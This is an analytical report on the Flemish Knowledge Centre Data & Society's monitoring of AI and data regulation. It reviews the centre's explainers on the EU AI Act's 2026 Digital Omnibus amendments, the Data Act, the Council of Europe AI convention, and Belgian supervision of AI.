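# Policy monitoring of AI and data regulation by the Knowledge Centre Data &amp; Society

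## The centre and how it follows policy

The Knowledge Centre Data & Society (in Dutch, Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij) is a public centre of expertise in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking northern part of Belgium. It works on the legal, ethical and social aspects of artificial intelligence (AI) and data. Research groups at three universities, in Brussels, Leuven and Ghent, run it with money from the Flemish government. As part of its policy monitoring, one of its tasks, the staff follow new legislation and government plans on AI and data and explain the changes to companies, policymakers and others in Flanders. Much of this work concerns the AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to their risk and use. Belgium's federal government and the Flemish government also have their own AI policies, and the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has produced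 a treaty on AI.

### Origin, partners and funding

The centre originated in the Flemish AI plan. The OECD's *Action Plan AI*, an entry in its database of AI policies, lists the creation of a knowledge centre on data and society among the plan's original objectives, alongside strategic research and the uptake of AI. EWI, the Flemish Department of Economy, Science and Innovation, dates the Flemish initiative to around February 2019, when ministers of the member states welcomed the European Commission's first coordinated AI plan, published in December 2018. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) gives 2018 as the launch year of the Flemish plan and €30 million as its budget. The earlier date may refer to the plan's announcement, since the Flemish government approved it in 2019.

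The centre's budget is harder to determine. *De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues, 2023) summarises the evaluation of the plan that the consultancy Technopolis carried out for the Flemish government, and divides the plan's budget into three pillars. Research received about €12 million a year, adoption of AI by companies about €15 million, and a third pillar of supporting policy about €5 million. The total matches the €32 million a year in the OECD's *Flemish Policy Plan AI* (2025). The third pillar includes the centre, the Flemish AI Academy, which trains researchers and professionals, amai!, a programme of science communication and citizen science, and work on digital skills by VLAIO, the Flemish agency for innovation and entrepreneurship. The centre's own budget must therefore have been well below €5 million a year.

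Hilde Crevits, then Flemish minister of innovation, opened the centre on the campus of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). The IT trade publication Computable reported at the time that the centre was to turn research from the participating groups into accessible reports, guidelines and toolkits. Its job was to explain existing research more than to do new research, which accounts for the form of its later policy explainers.

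The three partners are imec-SMIT at VUB, the Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP) at KU Leuven, and imec-MICT at Ghent University. The Brussels and Ghent groups are both attached to imec, a large Flemish research institute for microchips and digital technology. CiTiP provides the legal expertise. The Brussels group studies data governance, data-driven policymaking, digital inclusion and citizen engagement. It lists the centre as one of its three outreach programmes; the others are on media literacy and media research. The Ghent group works on media, innovation and communication technologies. This division of labour is inferred from the groups' fields and may be looser in practice. Pieter Duysburgh, for instance, whom VUB introduces as co-coordinator of the centre, works on digital inclusion, participation, citizen science, new technology in the workplace and ethics in practice.

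Two steering groups oversee the centre, its own and the one for the whole AI plan. Van der Graaf and colleagues found that largely the same parties sat on both and called the arrangement inefficient, though they saw no sign that it was ineffective. They also found that the third pillar had limited contact with the other two.

The centre was originally designed to work through umbrella organisations rather than reach every Flemish company itself. According to VUB's description of the set-up, it supports these organisations with knowledge, guidelines and courses for trainers, and they pass the material on through their existing channels. For the policy monitoring, a short explainer that a trade federation can forward to its members therefore suits this purpose better than a long legal commentary.

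### Which governments, and which kinds of rules

A Flemish company or public office that uses AI can face different kinds of rules and plans from at least three levels of government.

An EU regulation is law in every member state as soon as it applies. The AI Act is such a regulation, and *EU AI Act and the Food System* notes that its rules apply directly in all EU jurisdictions. A firm in Ghent therefore has to comply without any vote in the Flemish or Belgian parliament. National politics still matters for the work left to member states, above all choosing the authorities that will supervise the rules.

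The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, so it binds only the parties that join it and applies to states before companies. It requires those parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from data collection to use. GPPi (2026), a think tank in Berlin, calls it the first binding treaty on AI and argues that its success depends on winning over states beyond the Council of Europe's usual partners. The European Commission represents the EU's member states in the convention, so even this treaty reaches Flanders partly through the EU.

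Government strategies set goals and allocate money but place no legal duty on companies. Examples are the Flemish AI plan and Belgium's National Convergence Plan for the Development of Artificial Intelligence, of October 2022. OECD's *AI initiatives from Belgium* summarises the national plan's nine objectives, which range from trustworthy AI and cybersecurity to health care, mobility and education. The headline "new AI policy" could refer to a strategy, which may offer a business a subsidy, or to a regulation, which may require it to change a product.

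Policy monitoring is more complicated in Belgium because the country divides powers by subject, and a Flemish decree has the same legal force as a federal act. The federal level handles justice, social security and most of consumer protection. The regions handle areas such as economic support, employment and the environment, and the language communities handle education and culture. Flanders has merged its regional and community institutions into one parliament and one government. Software that helps to grade pupils therefore involves Flemish education policy, while the safety of a consumer product is mainly a federal matter, and the AI Act can apply to both.

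AI policy is divided in the same way. OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, which is based on a survey and interviews from 2024, describes two federal departments leading the national plan while Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels each carry out their own. The federal economy department was coordinating the introduction of the AI Act at the time. An advisory Orientation Committee, in place since May 2024, includes federal and regional authorities, universities, regulators and industry. A Flemish policymaker therefore needed to follow the Flemish government for Flemish funding and other levels of government for decisions on who enforces the AI Act in Belgium.

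The centre's *Belgian and Flemish Policy Makers' Guide to AI Regulation* (2022) is a six-page paper in English for both Belgian and Flemish policy makers. It opens with the argument that all software is a product of human action, so governments can regulate how people make it and hold developers and operators accountable when it goes wrong. On this view, disputes over the definition of AI distract from the work of regulating it.

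### From a new rule to a publication

The centre says it "monitors policy and legislative developments at Flemish, Belgian, and European levels". This description comes from *Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij*, the entry that accompanies one of its staff at CPDP, a yearly conference on privacy and data protection. The entry also mentions research, practical tools, workshops and the tracking of public attitudes to AI, and adds that the centre works from an annual plan which it aligns with social and policy needs. Monitoring therefore shares staff with other work, and the centre sets some of its priorities a year at a time.

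The entry doesn't list the sources that the staff watch, but the centre's publications give a fair idea of them. Some start from a formal step in EU lawmaking. The centre's timeline of AI Act deadlines, published on 26 August 2026, starts from the vote in which the member states' governments, in the Council, gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the AI Act. The timeline refers throughout to numbered articles and annexes, which suggests that the staff work from the legal text. Other publications start from a single provision. *De verplichting van de AI Act m.b.t. AI-geletterdheid in 4 vragen*, from the centre's tools, covers Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy among staff, in four questions, including what the term means and what the minimum requirements are.

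In other cases the centre has taken part in the policy process it reports on. On 4 June 2020, while the European Commission was collecting reactions to its white paper on AI, the centre held its own consultation, and it published the main points that September as *European Commission AI white paper* (2020). A blog of 23 October 2026, *Geef je AI-principes een ruggengraat* ("Give your AI principles a backbone"), discusses how the Flemish administration should govern its own use of AI and how the government's AI principles can become guidelines, procedures and responsibilities. The centre developed the vision in that blog with UNESCO's team for the ethics of AI and the AI centre of expertise at Digitaal Vlaanderen, the Flemish government's digital agency, using conversations with experts and three workshops. Because the centre helped to write what the blog describes, the blog is useful as an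 insider's account but not as an outside assessment of Flemish policy.

Little is public about who decides which developments get an item. Researchers and communication staff do the writing. imec-SMIT's staff profile *Willemien Laenens* describes a project and communication assistant at the centre who also works on ethics in practice. A student may help with lighter tasks. The supporting tasks listed in the centre's *Vacature jobstudent*, for a job from September 2026 to January 2027, mostly concern public events but include short news items, social media and updates to web pages. Bylines vary with the format. The October blog has a section on its author, while the August timeline appears under the centre's name alone. The missing byline is a small drawback for a legal explainer, because readers cannot see whether a lawyer wrote it.

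The centre's website has a news section and a newsletter for short updates, and a publications section where each item has a date, theme and type. The format closest to policy monitoring in the strict sense is *brAInfood*, a series of short downloadable explainers. The *brAInfood* of 26 August 2026, for example, opens with a short explanation of why the AI Act's deadlines have moved. It then gives the timeline as a PDF that readers can print and use on its own, a list of the main changes to the Act with a few sentences on each, and a section on next steps.

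An older issue, *Hoe is de AI-levenscyclus gereguleerd?* (2024), instead goes through the life of an AI system phase by phase and explains which bodies of law matter to developers in each. It begins with design, when developers define the problem and divide their data into sets for training, validation and testing. The centre covers the most relevant bodies of law and does not claim to cover them all. This helps a developer who knows what stage a project has reached but not which laws to look up. The centre released the issue under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it with credit, which fits the plan of working through umbrella organisations.

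The dated examples suggest that the centre publishes these explainers some time after events rather than on a fixed schedule. The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 (IAPP, *Rewriting the rules of AI*), and the centre published its timeline 30 days later. That delay does little harm to a company planning months ahead, but it would matter more to someone who needed to know on the day itself.

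The centre works in Dutch and English. The timeline, the literacy tool and the October blog are available in both languages, and the 2022 guide for policymakers is in English. The language menu on those web pages does not offer French or German, Belgium's other official languages, which is understandable for a centre with a Flemish assignment, even when the subject is federal policy. Its events also mix Dutch and English. One afternoon event had three parallel sessions in each language, according to the programme on VUB's website. The English sessions covered topics including tools for applying the AI Act and the supervision of AI in Belgium, while the Dutch sessions included a panel on the Flemish AI plan.

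### The name "policy monitor"

In 2026, the main menu of the centre's website lists themes, publications, tools, a calendar and news, and on some pages tailored services. The footer adds the newsletter. "Policy monitor" (in Dutch, *beleidsmonitor*) is not a heading in the main menu, though the phrase sounds like the title of a series with numbered issues and an archive. An explainer about a new law appears among the publications, under a theme such as "AI Act and legislation", next to blogs and other material.

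The website's menu is poor evidence of what the centre published in the past, because any earlier series may have ended or moved into the general list of publications. This report therefore can't give a start or end date for one. The 2026 site does support describing monitoring as a continuing task, with results spread over news items, the newsletter, explainers, tools and blogs. Anyone who wants a complete record of the centre's reporting on Belgian supervision of AI, for example, has to search several sections.

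### How far beyond Europe

The centre describes its monitoring as Flemish, Belgian and European, and there is little evidence that it extends further. The work that comes closest is a project with UNESCO, a United Nations agency that has its own recommendation on the ethics of AI. The project was about the Flemish administration, and an EU programme of technical support for governments funded it, so having UNESCO as a partner does not show that the centre monitors AI policy worldwide.

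The Council of Europe's convention is a stronger case, because countries outside Europe can join it. But a European organisation drew it up, so the word "European" in the centre's description still covers it, and the staff can follow the treaty without tracking legislation in the United States or China.

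## Reporting on the AI Act and its 2026 amendments

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and ICTRecht, a Dutch legal consultancy, divides them into four groups. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and allows high-risk systems under strict requirements. A system is high-risk if Annex III lists its use, for example in education, employment or law enforcement, or if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as those on toys and lifts. A system with a use listed in Annex III can be exempt if, for instance, it only does preparatory work. Transparency duties apply to chatbots and systems that generate text, images or sound, and all other systems count as minimal or no risk. General-purpose AI models, which developers can build into many different systems, have separate rules. Most duties fall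 on the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, which uses it professionally.

### Before the amendments

The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. The centre had already written about the law in its 2020 consultation on the Commission's white paper and its 2022 guide for policymakers. *Hoe is de AI-levenscyclus gereguleerd?*, the *brAInfood* issue on the AI life cycle, dates from January 2024, before the final text, so a developer needs a later source for the Act's requirements.

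The centre's 2026 publications are narrower. They mostly cover the AI Act alone, focusing on when its duties start and what organisations must do to comply. The most extensive is the timeline the centre made after the EU changed the deadlines.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package on digital rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites two delays in its recitals, the opening paragraphs that give the reasons for an EU law. The technical standards that help providers of high-risk systems comply were late, as were the national authorities and procedures for assessing those systems. Companies therefore faced a heavier burden than the legislators had expected.

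Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026. The Council approved it on 29 June, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation was signed on 8 July, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk rules for Annex III would otherwise have begun to apply six days later, on 2 August.

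### What the timeline contains

Each entry in the PDF of the Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *AI Act timeline* has a coloured bar. White marks a date that the Digital Omnibus did not change, red marks an old deadline that no longer applies, and green marks a new deadline or duty. Readers who only want the current timeline can skip the red entries, but these are useful to the many organisations that had already planned around the old dates, because they show which parts of those plans are out of date.

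The main deadlines in the PDF are as follows.

| Date | What applies from then | Change from the original Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans; duty on AI literacy | Same date, weaker literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for new general-purpose AI models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; start of enforcement | None for new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 | New |
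| 2 August 2027 | Rules for older general-purpose models; a national test environment ("sandbox") in each member state | Sandboxes a year later |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems under Annex III | Was 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems under Annex I | Was 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | None |

The centre notes in the PDF that it left out the tasks of the Commission and supervisory authorities to keep the overview clear. The overview still includes the sandboxes, which are a task for governments, and the Commission's deadline for a set of further rules. These exceptions are sensible because both matter to companies.

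The centre's web page *Tijdlijn AI Act* also covers changes in substance that don't obviously belong on a timeline, including the weaker literacy duty, wider permission to use sensitive data to detect bias, the treatment of machinery, and lighter rules for small mid-cap companies, which are too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Where the centre gives article and annex numbers, a compliance officer can look up the provision, but a shop owner who has never seen Annex I will probably need help.

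### The summary against the regulation

The centre's dates for the high-risk rules are correct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also gives December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I. It gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for both, whereas the centre gives 2 August 2027 for Annex I. The centre is right, since the recitals give August 2027 as the month by which all of the original Act was to apply.

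The short descriptions of what changed vary more in quality. Readers can compare them with the text Parliament adopted in June, because *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026) confirms that this text corresponds to the final regulation.

The PDF and the web page describe the new ban differently. The PDF describes a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person without consent. Taken literally, that could cover any general image generator that someone misuses. The web page is more exact. For providers, the ban covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it. For deployers, it covers using a system to make the material. This matches the recitals,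 but the centre does not mention two limits that the legislators set out there: the ban on intimate content covers only realistic depictions, and a deployer who produces banned material by accident does not break the rule. For a company that offers an image generator, the web page is therefore a better guide than the PDF, and the regulation itself is better still.

The centre reports the rules on sensitive data accurately. Data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, such as health, ethnic origin and religion. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process this data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The Digital Omnibus extends this to deployers and to other AI systems and models. The centre also reports the main condition, which is that an organisation may do this only when no alternative, including synthetic or anonymised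 data, will work. Without that condition, readers could easily mistake the change for a general licence to collect sensitive data.

The centre's summary of the machinery change is correct but incomplete. It explains that AI in machines now has to meet only the safety rules of its own sector, because the legislators moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. It doesn't mention that the Commission may add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the rules under the machinery regulation, as EUbusiness reports. A machine builder who read only the centre's summary could therefore conclude that AI-specific requirements had been permanently removed.

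The centre calls the change for small mid-caps a *vrijstelling* ("exemption"), which is too strong. The recitals describe extending several existing measures for small companies to them where appropriate. VLEVA's *Digitaal pakket* (2025), a presentation on the Commission's original proposal by the liaison agency between Flanders and the EU, lists simpler technical documentation, a quality management system proportionate to the company's size, and milder fines. These measures reduce the work of complying, but the companies must still comply. VLEVA also gives the size limits of 750 employees, €150 million in annual turnover and a balance sheet total of €129 million. The centre omits these limits and gives the reason for the change instead, which is less useful to a company checking whether it qualifies.

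Another change concerns products under Annex I that already have strict sectoral rules. Those rules can take precedence over the AI Act's requirements where they protect people equally well. The centre correctly states in its PDF that the Commission must settle the details by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts, which are rules that supplement a law. EUbusiness calls them implementing acts, which are a different legal instrument. Manufacturers can benefit from the change only once the Commission has named the products and requirements concerned.

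The PDF has no entry for the new definition of "safety component", which helps determine whether a system under Annex I is high-risk. Under the amended Act, a system counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count. The omission is understandable in a timeline because a definition has no deadline, but the new definition could matter more to some manufacturers than the extra year.

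### A company that screens job applicants

An invented example shows how an organisation can use the timeline. A logistics company in Ghent with 300 employees buys a chatbot that answers job applicants' questions and software that ranks their applications. The company is the deployer and the software maker is the provider. The ranking software is high-risk because recruitment is one of the employment uses in Annex III and ranking candidates goes beyond preparatory work.

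Some duties already apply. Since February 2025 the company has had to take measures to support AI literacy among the recruiters who use the software. Since August 2026 applicants must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot. This duty falls mainly on the chatbot's provider, so the company should check that its supplier has met it. If the supplier also offers to read applicants' emotions in video interviews, the company should get legal advice before accepting, because the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace has applied since February 2025.

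The high-risk rules follow on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than in the original Act. According to a note under that date in the PDF, if the software was on the market before then, the high-risk duties apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The personnel manager should therefore ask the supplier when this version came on the market and which updates it plans. A city council that already uses the same software does not get this exemption. It and its supplier must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the software does not change.

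The PDF is less helpful on what the company must do in December 2027. Under that date the centre lists risk management, data quality and human oversight, but these are duties of the provider. The company would have to look up the Act's separate list of duties for deployers. With 300 employees, it may well qualify for the relief for small mid-caps, but this will not help it much because simpler technical documentation mainly benefits companies that build high-risk systems. That would change if the company developed its own ranking software and became a provider.

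If the company suspects that the software ranks applicants of a certain ethnic origin lower, the wider permission to process sensitive data may now give it a legal basis for testing this with real data, provided that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough.

### How quickly the centre reported

The web page is dated 26 August 2026, 58 days after the Council's final approval. The original deadline for the Annex III high-risk rules was 2 August, so a company that relied on the page alone would not have learned in time that this deadline no longer applied.

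The PDF, however, is marked July 2026. UNIZO, the Flemish organisation for the self-employed and small businesses, hosts a copy in English. If the centre released the file that month, readers had it between two and 32 days after the Council's vote, and before the old deadline. The 30 days between the regulation's entry into force and the web page would then overstate the wait. The month on a document is weaker evidence than a dated web page, since the centre may have finished the file in July and released it later, but it still makes it unsafe to conclude that the centre was two months late.

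Other organisations also reported the changes quickly. EUbusiness published its article on the day of the Council's approval. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the entry into force on 27 July as still to come, so it was probably online before that date. The German learning platform AI Campus published *EU AI Act* (2026), a note on the literacy duty, on 28 July. A Flemish company that needed the news at once could find it elsewhere, but the centre's version gave a full set of dates in Dutch, with the old ones still visible.

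The timeline's licence is stricter than that of the 2024 issue on the AI life cycle. It allows people to share the PDF unchanged for non-commercial purposes, but not to distribute an adapted version. A trade federation can put the file on its website, but to publish a version with only the dates for its own sector, it would need the centre's permission or would have to write one from scratch.

### The literacy explainer after the change

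The July 2026 amendment changed the wording of the AI Act's literacy duty but not its starting date. An explainer that was correct in 2025 could therefore mislead readers after the amendment. *De verplichting van de AI Act m.b.t. AI-geletterdheid in 4 vragen*, the centre's explainer on the duty, reflects the change. It is dated 29 August 2026, 33 days after the amendment took effect, and prints the old and new Article 4 one after the other, with a link to the amending regulation.

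Under the new text, providers and deployers must take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff and others who work with AI on their behalf, but no individual has to reach a particular level. The centre calls this an *inspanningsverbintenis*, the Belgian legal term for a duty to make an effort rather than achieve a result. It adds that employers do not have to measure their employees' knowledge systematically, but warns that deployers of high-risk systems must still assign human oversight to competent people under a different article. That warning is the most useful part of the page for the company in Ghent, where a manager who had heard only that the literacy rules were softer might cut training for the recruiters who have to supervise the software.

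On the timeline's web page, the centre describes the old duty as one to guarantee that staff had sufficient AI literacy. But the old Article 4, as quoted in the explainer, required measures to ensure a sufficient level "as far as possible", so the change is smaller than the web page suggests. AI Campus similarly describes the amendment as a pragmatic recalibration of a duty that remains mandatory.

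The centre writes that the emphasis now lies more on support from the Commission and the member states than on penalties, which goes slightly further than the law. The recitals partly back this reading, because they call literacy a strategic priority regardless of possible sanctions. But the claim is a forecast of how authorities will behave, and employers can't rely on it to mean that nobody will enforce the duty.

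### Other work on the Act

The centre has also covered the transparency duties that began in August 2026. *AI Act transparantievereisten* is an undated tool that guides organisations through their obligations in three steps if they use a chatbot or make text and images with AI. The company in Ghent could use it for its chatbot, which the timeline covers in only a few lines.

Besides reporting on the AI Act, the Kenniscentrum looked in 2026 for AI providers, their suppliers and lawyers with experience of IT contracts to join a "policy prototyping" exercise, in which participants study how a rule could work in practice. The exercise concerned the minimum that contracts under Article 25(4) should contain. That article covers agreements between providers of high-risk systems and the companies that supply them with components or services. The centre reopened its call for participants, possibly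 because the first round attracted too few.

On 2 December 2026, the day the new ban took effect, the centre published *Terugblik Flanders AI Forum 2026*, a short review of three sessions at a Flemish AI event, with links to the presentations. It filed the review under the AI Act, AI literacy and the workplace, so the AI Act theme on its website includes event reports as well as legal explainers.

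### The dispute over the amendments

The centre explains what the Digital Omnibus changed but seldom says whether the changes were a good idea. It uses words such as "relaxed" and "postponed", which show the direction of the changes. When it gives reasons, as it does for the small mid-caps, it reports those of the legislators.

Those reasons are in dispute. In its press release *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament presented the amendments as a way to support companies while keeping the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo argues that the AI Act regulates too much and places excessive requirements on high-risk systems, and that the EU has gained time without solving either problem. If so, the company in Ghent would face much the same burden in December 2027 as it would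 have faced in August 2026.

Many civil society groups reject the description of the changes as technical simplification, according to the European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026). The Good Lobby welcomes the new ban on systems for non-consensual intimate imagery because it addresses a concrete harm, but points out that the largest companies are often better able to absorb compliance costs than smaller competitors, researchers and civil society.

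The timeline contains the facts behind part of this dispute, though the centre does not link the two. The high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Moving the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 therefore also exempts systems released in the 16 months between. If a provider launches recruitment software in early 2027, for example, it gets an exemption rather than just a delay, and the job applicants whom the software ranks may go without the Act's high-risk protections for as long as the design stays the same.

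## Reporting on the Data Act, the Council of Europe convention and Belgian and Flemish policy

The centre has published several items solely on the AI Act, but its work on other laws and policies is more scattered. It covers the Data Act in a short passage of a longer explainer, while Belgian and Flemish policy comes up in a guide, a blog and sessions at events. The centre may also have reported on these subjects in its *Beleidsmonitor* ("policy monitor"). An undated overview of AI support for local authorities, from the Vlaamse overheid (the Flemish administration), lists the monitor among the centre's services, separately from its publications.

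### Access to data from connected products

The Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, sets out who may use which data and on what terms. The European Commission's *Data Act explained* describes it as a way to make data, especially industrial data, more available and to divide its value fairly. Much of the Act concerns connected products, which collect data during use and can transmit it. Digital Government's *European Data Act has come into force* (2025), a Dutch government news item, gives smartwatches and cars as examples. Despite that headline, the Act had been in force since January 2024 and began to apply on 12 September 2025, the date of the news item.

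Suppose the logistics company in Ghent also runs a fleet of connected delivery vans, which send mileage, fault codes and battery readings to their manufacturer. As the user of the vans, the company can ask the manufacturer for this data free of charge. It can also have the manufacturer pass the data to another business, such as an independent garage or a software firm that predicts breakdowns. The manufacturer may ask that business for reasonable compensation, and the business may not use the data to develop a competing van. The right covers data the manufacturer can readily obtain, but not the conclusions from its own analysis of the data.

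The Knowledge Centre Data & Society wrote about the Data Act in *Hoe is de AI-levenscyclus gereguleerd?*, which also appeared in English as *How is the AI lifecycle regulated?* The issue came out in January 2024, some twenty months before companies could use the Act's new rights. It discusses the Act alongside copyright and professional secrecy under the design phase, when developers gather training data. In three sentences, the centre advises developers to be aware of the Act's rights of access to data from connected products and its rules on unfair contract terms.

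This was an early and useful pointer for a developer who had never heard of the Act, but the passage leaves out who holds the right of access. The software firm in the example can't demand the van data for itself, so it must first persuade its customer, the logistics company, to request it. The passage also gives no starting date, so a developer reading it in early 2024 could have assumed that the rights already applied.

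The centre advises developers that they don't have to accept unfair terms, but the law goes further. If one business imposes an unfair term about data on another, the term does not bind the other business, even if it has signed the contract. One example is a clause that gives the supplier the sole right to decide whether the data it delivered meets the contract.

Elsewhere in the issue, the centre explains that developers who train a system on personal data must also follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and need a legal basis for using the data. The GDPR matters for the vans because their location data can show where each driver has been. The Data Act does not give the logistics company a legal basis for passing on its drivers' personal data, so the company has to find one in the GDPR. The centre's passages on the two laws are therefore more useful when read together. The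 passage on liability is more dated, because it describes a proposed AI liability directive that the Commission withdrew in 2025.

The issue does not mention "access by design", a duty that began more recently. Connected products that come onto the EU market after 12 September 2026 must give users direct access to their data where relevant and technically feasible. The logistics company may have to request the data from the manufacturer for a van bought in 2025, while a van that comes onto the market in 2027 should usually make the data available directly.

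Enforcement has been slower. According to *Regulating Data* (2026), a newsletter of 5 October from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, only a small number of member states had designated operational authorities for the Data Act. In Belgium, the law needed to implement the Act was still a preliminary draft in May 2026, when the Belgian Data Protection Authority gave its opinion on it. That opinion, *Advies nr. 103/2026* (2026), shows that the draft would also amend a law of January 2003, apparently the one on BIPT, the federal regulator for post and telecommunications. This suggests that the government wanted BIPT to help enforce the Data Act. Without an operational authority, a company still has its rights when a manufacturer refuses to share data, but it may have to go to court to use them.

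### The data omnibus

The Data Act may change before many companies have used it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed two regulations to simplify digital rules. A Dutch parliamentary paper in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Netherlands' official publications, calls them *Omnibus AI* and *Omnibus Digitaal*. *Omnibus AI* became the Digital Omnibus on AI, the subject of the centre's 2026 timeline. *Omnibus Digitaal* is the data omnibus, which covers existing EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity, among other subjects. When the timeline reports that the EU adopted "the Digital Omnibus", it means the AI regulation, so its report does not show that the Data Act has changed.

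The Commission's proposal would merge three other sets of EU data rules into the Data Act. Governments could demand data from companies only in connection with public emergencies, whereas the current Act also allows this in some other cases. The proposal would also let manufacturers refuse access in one more case, when there is a high risk that their trade secrets will end up in countries outside the EU that protect them less well. This last change could matter most to the logistics company. If its software firm belonged to a group based outside the EU, the manufacturer might use the new rule to withhold some of the van data.

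The member states' governments negotiated compromise texts under the Irish presidency of the Council and agreed their position on 21 October 2026. The existing Data Act still applies until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a common text. The centre's issue on the AI life cycle predates the Commission's proposal by almost two years, so it does not cover these negotiations.

### The Council of Europe AI convention

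Unlike the AI Act, the Council of Europe AI convention does not classify AI systems by risk. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the convention's more abstract obligations are not necessarily weaker. The Council of Europe adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), and opened it for signature that September. Entry into force requires five ratifications. The Council of Europe's treaty office keeps the current list of signatures and ratifications.

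A search in English for the convention's name finds no item by the centre. This is weak evidence that the centre has not covered it, because much of the centre's work is in Dutch. The issue on the AI life cycle does not mention the convention either, but it came out four months before the convention was adopted.

### The Flemish and Belgian AI strategies

The Flemish AI plan is in its second period (2024–2028), which keeps the three pillars of the first, according to *AI laws and regulation in Belgium*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The research pillar received about €55 million in subsidies between 2019 and 2023, according to Departement EWI's evaluation of the first plan (2024). The supporting pillar, which includes the centre, has to raise public awareness of AI and develop guidelines, among other tasks.

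The centre therefore owes its existence to the policy it reports on. It knows the plan from the inside and can easily bring together the people who carry it out, as it did for a panel at one of its own events. The panel's title in VUB's programme was a question about what the Flemish AI programme is now and what it will be in five years. But because the centre depends on the plan for its funding, it is not well placed to judge whether the plan works, and the outside evaluation is a better starting point for that.

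Besides making an argument about definitions, the centre's 2022 *Belgian and Flemish Policy Makers' Guide to AI Regulation* rejects what it calls myths about the relevance of opacity to regulation. On this view, a government can regulate how developers work even if not everyone can see inside an AI system. The guide's summary presents this as an argument about how to regulate and does not mention the Belgian or Flemish strategies. A policymaker could use the argument to answer the objection that AI is too opaque to regulate, but would need other sources for each government's plans.

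The centre has also launched an AI voting guide, which VUB announced in the press release *Knowledge Centre Data & Society launches AI voting guide*. The release gives the centre's account on X, so it dates from after July 2023, when Twitter took that name. The guide was probably meant for the 2024 elections, when Belgians chose their European, federal and regional parliaments in June and their local councils in October.

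Besides the national convergence plan and the regional strategies, the OECD describes funding for AI projects from the language communities and an online platform that brings together information on the Flemish plan. The *Flemish Data Strategy* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes a separate plan by the Flemish government's digital agency to promote open data and common standards and to help local and regional authorities base decisions on data. In September 2025 the agency was working on a new version.

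### Who supervises the AI Act in Belgium

The AI Act required each member state to designate two types of authority by 2 August 2025. Market surveillance authorities check AI systems on the market, and notifying authorities approve the bodies that assess certain high-risk systems. Many countries missed the deadline. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted only nine member states that had designated both. To its knowledge, another 12 had legislative proposals pending.

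The centre also scheduled a session called "How should we organise supervision on AI in Belgium" at the event that included the panel on the Flemish plan. The title presents the choice as open, which suggests that the session took place before the federal government had settled on a main authority.

That authority is BIPT, the telecoms regulator, which also appears to have a role in the draft law on the Data Act. Glacis' *The EU AI Act in Belgium* dates the choice to a government declaration of 31 January 2025 and says that Belgium missed the August deadline and was still catching up in April 2026. Its account of the delay deserves some caution, because Glacis sells compliance services and benefits if compliance looks urgent. The ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* also names BIPT. It places Belgium among the 26.7% of mapped countries that have one main authority, while about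 two thirds of the mapped countries divide enforcement among existing regulators.

Belgium's main authority shares supervision with other bodies. According to Glacis, 21 bodies supervise fundamental rights under the Act, the data protection authority deals with personal data, and the regulators for medicines and financial services cover high-risk AI in their sectors. If a job applicant complains about the ranking software at the company in Ghent, BIPT could assess the product, the data protection authority could check how the applicant's data was used, and one of the 21 bodies could investigate possible discrimination. A short explainer on which authority handles which complaint would help companies and applicants.

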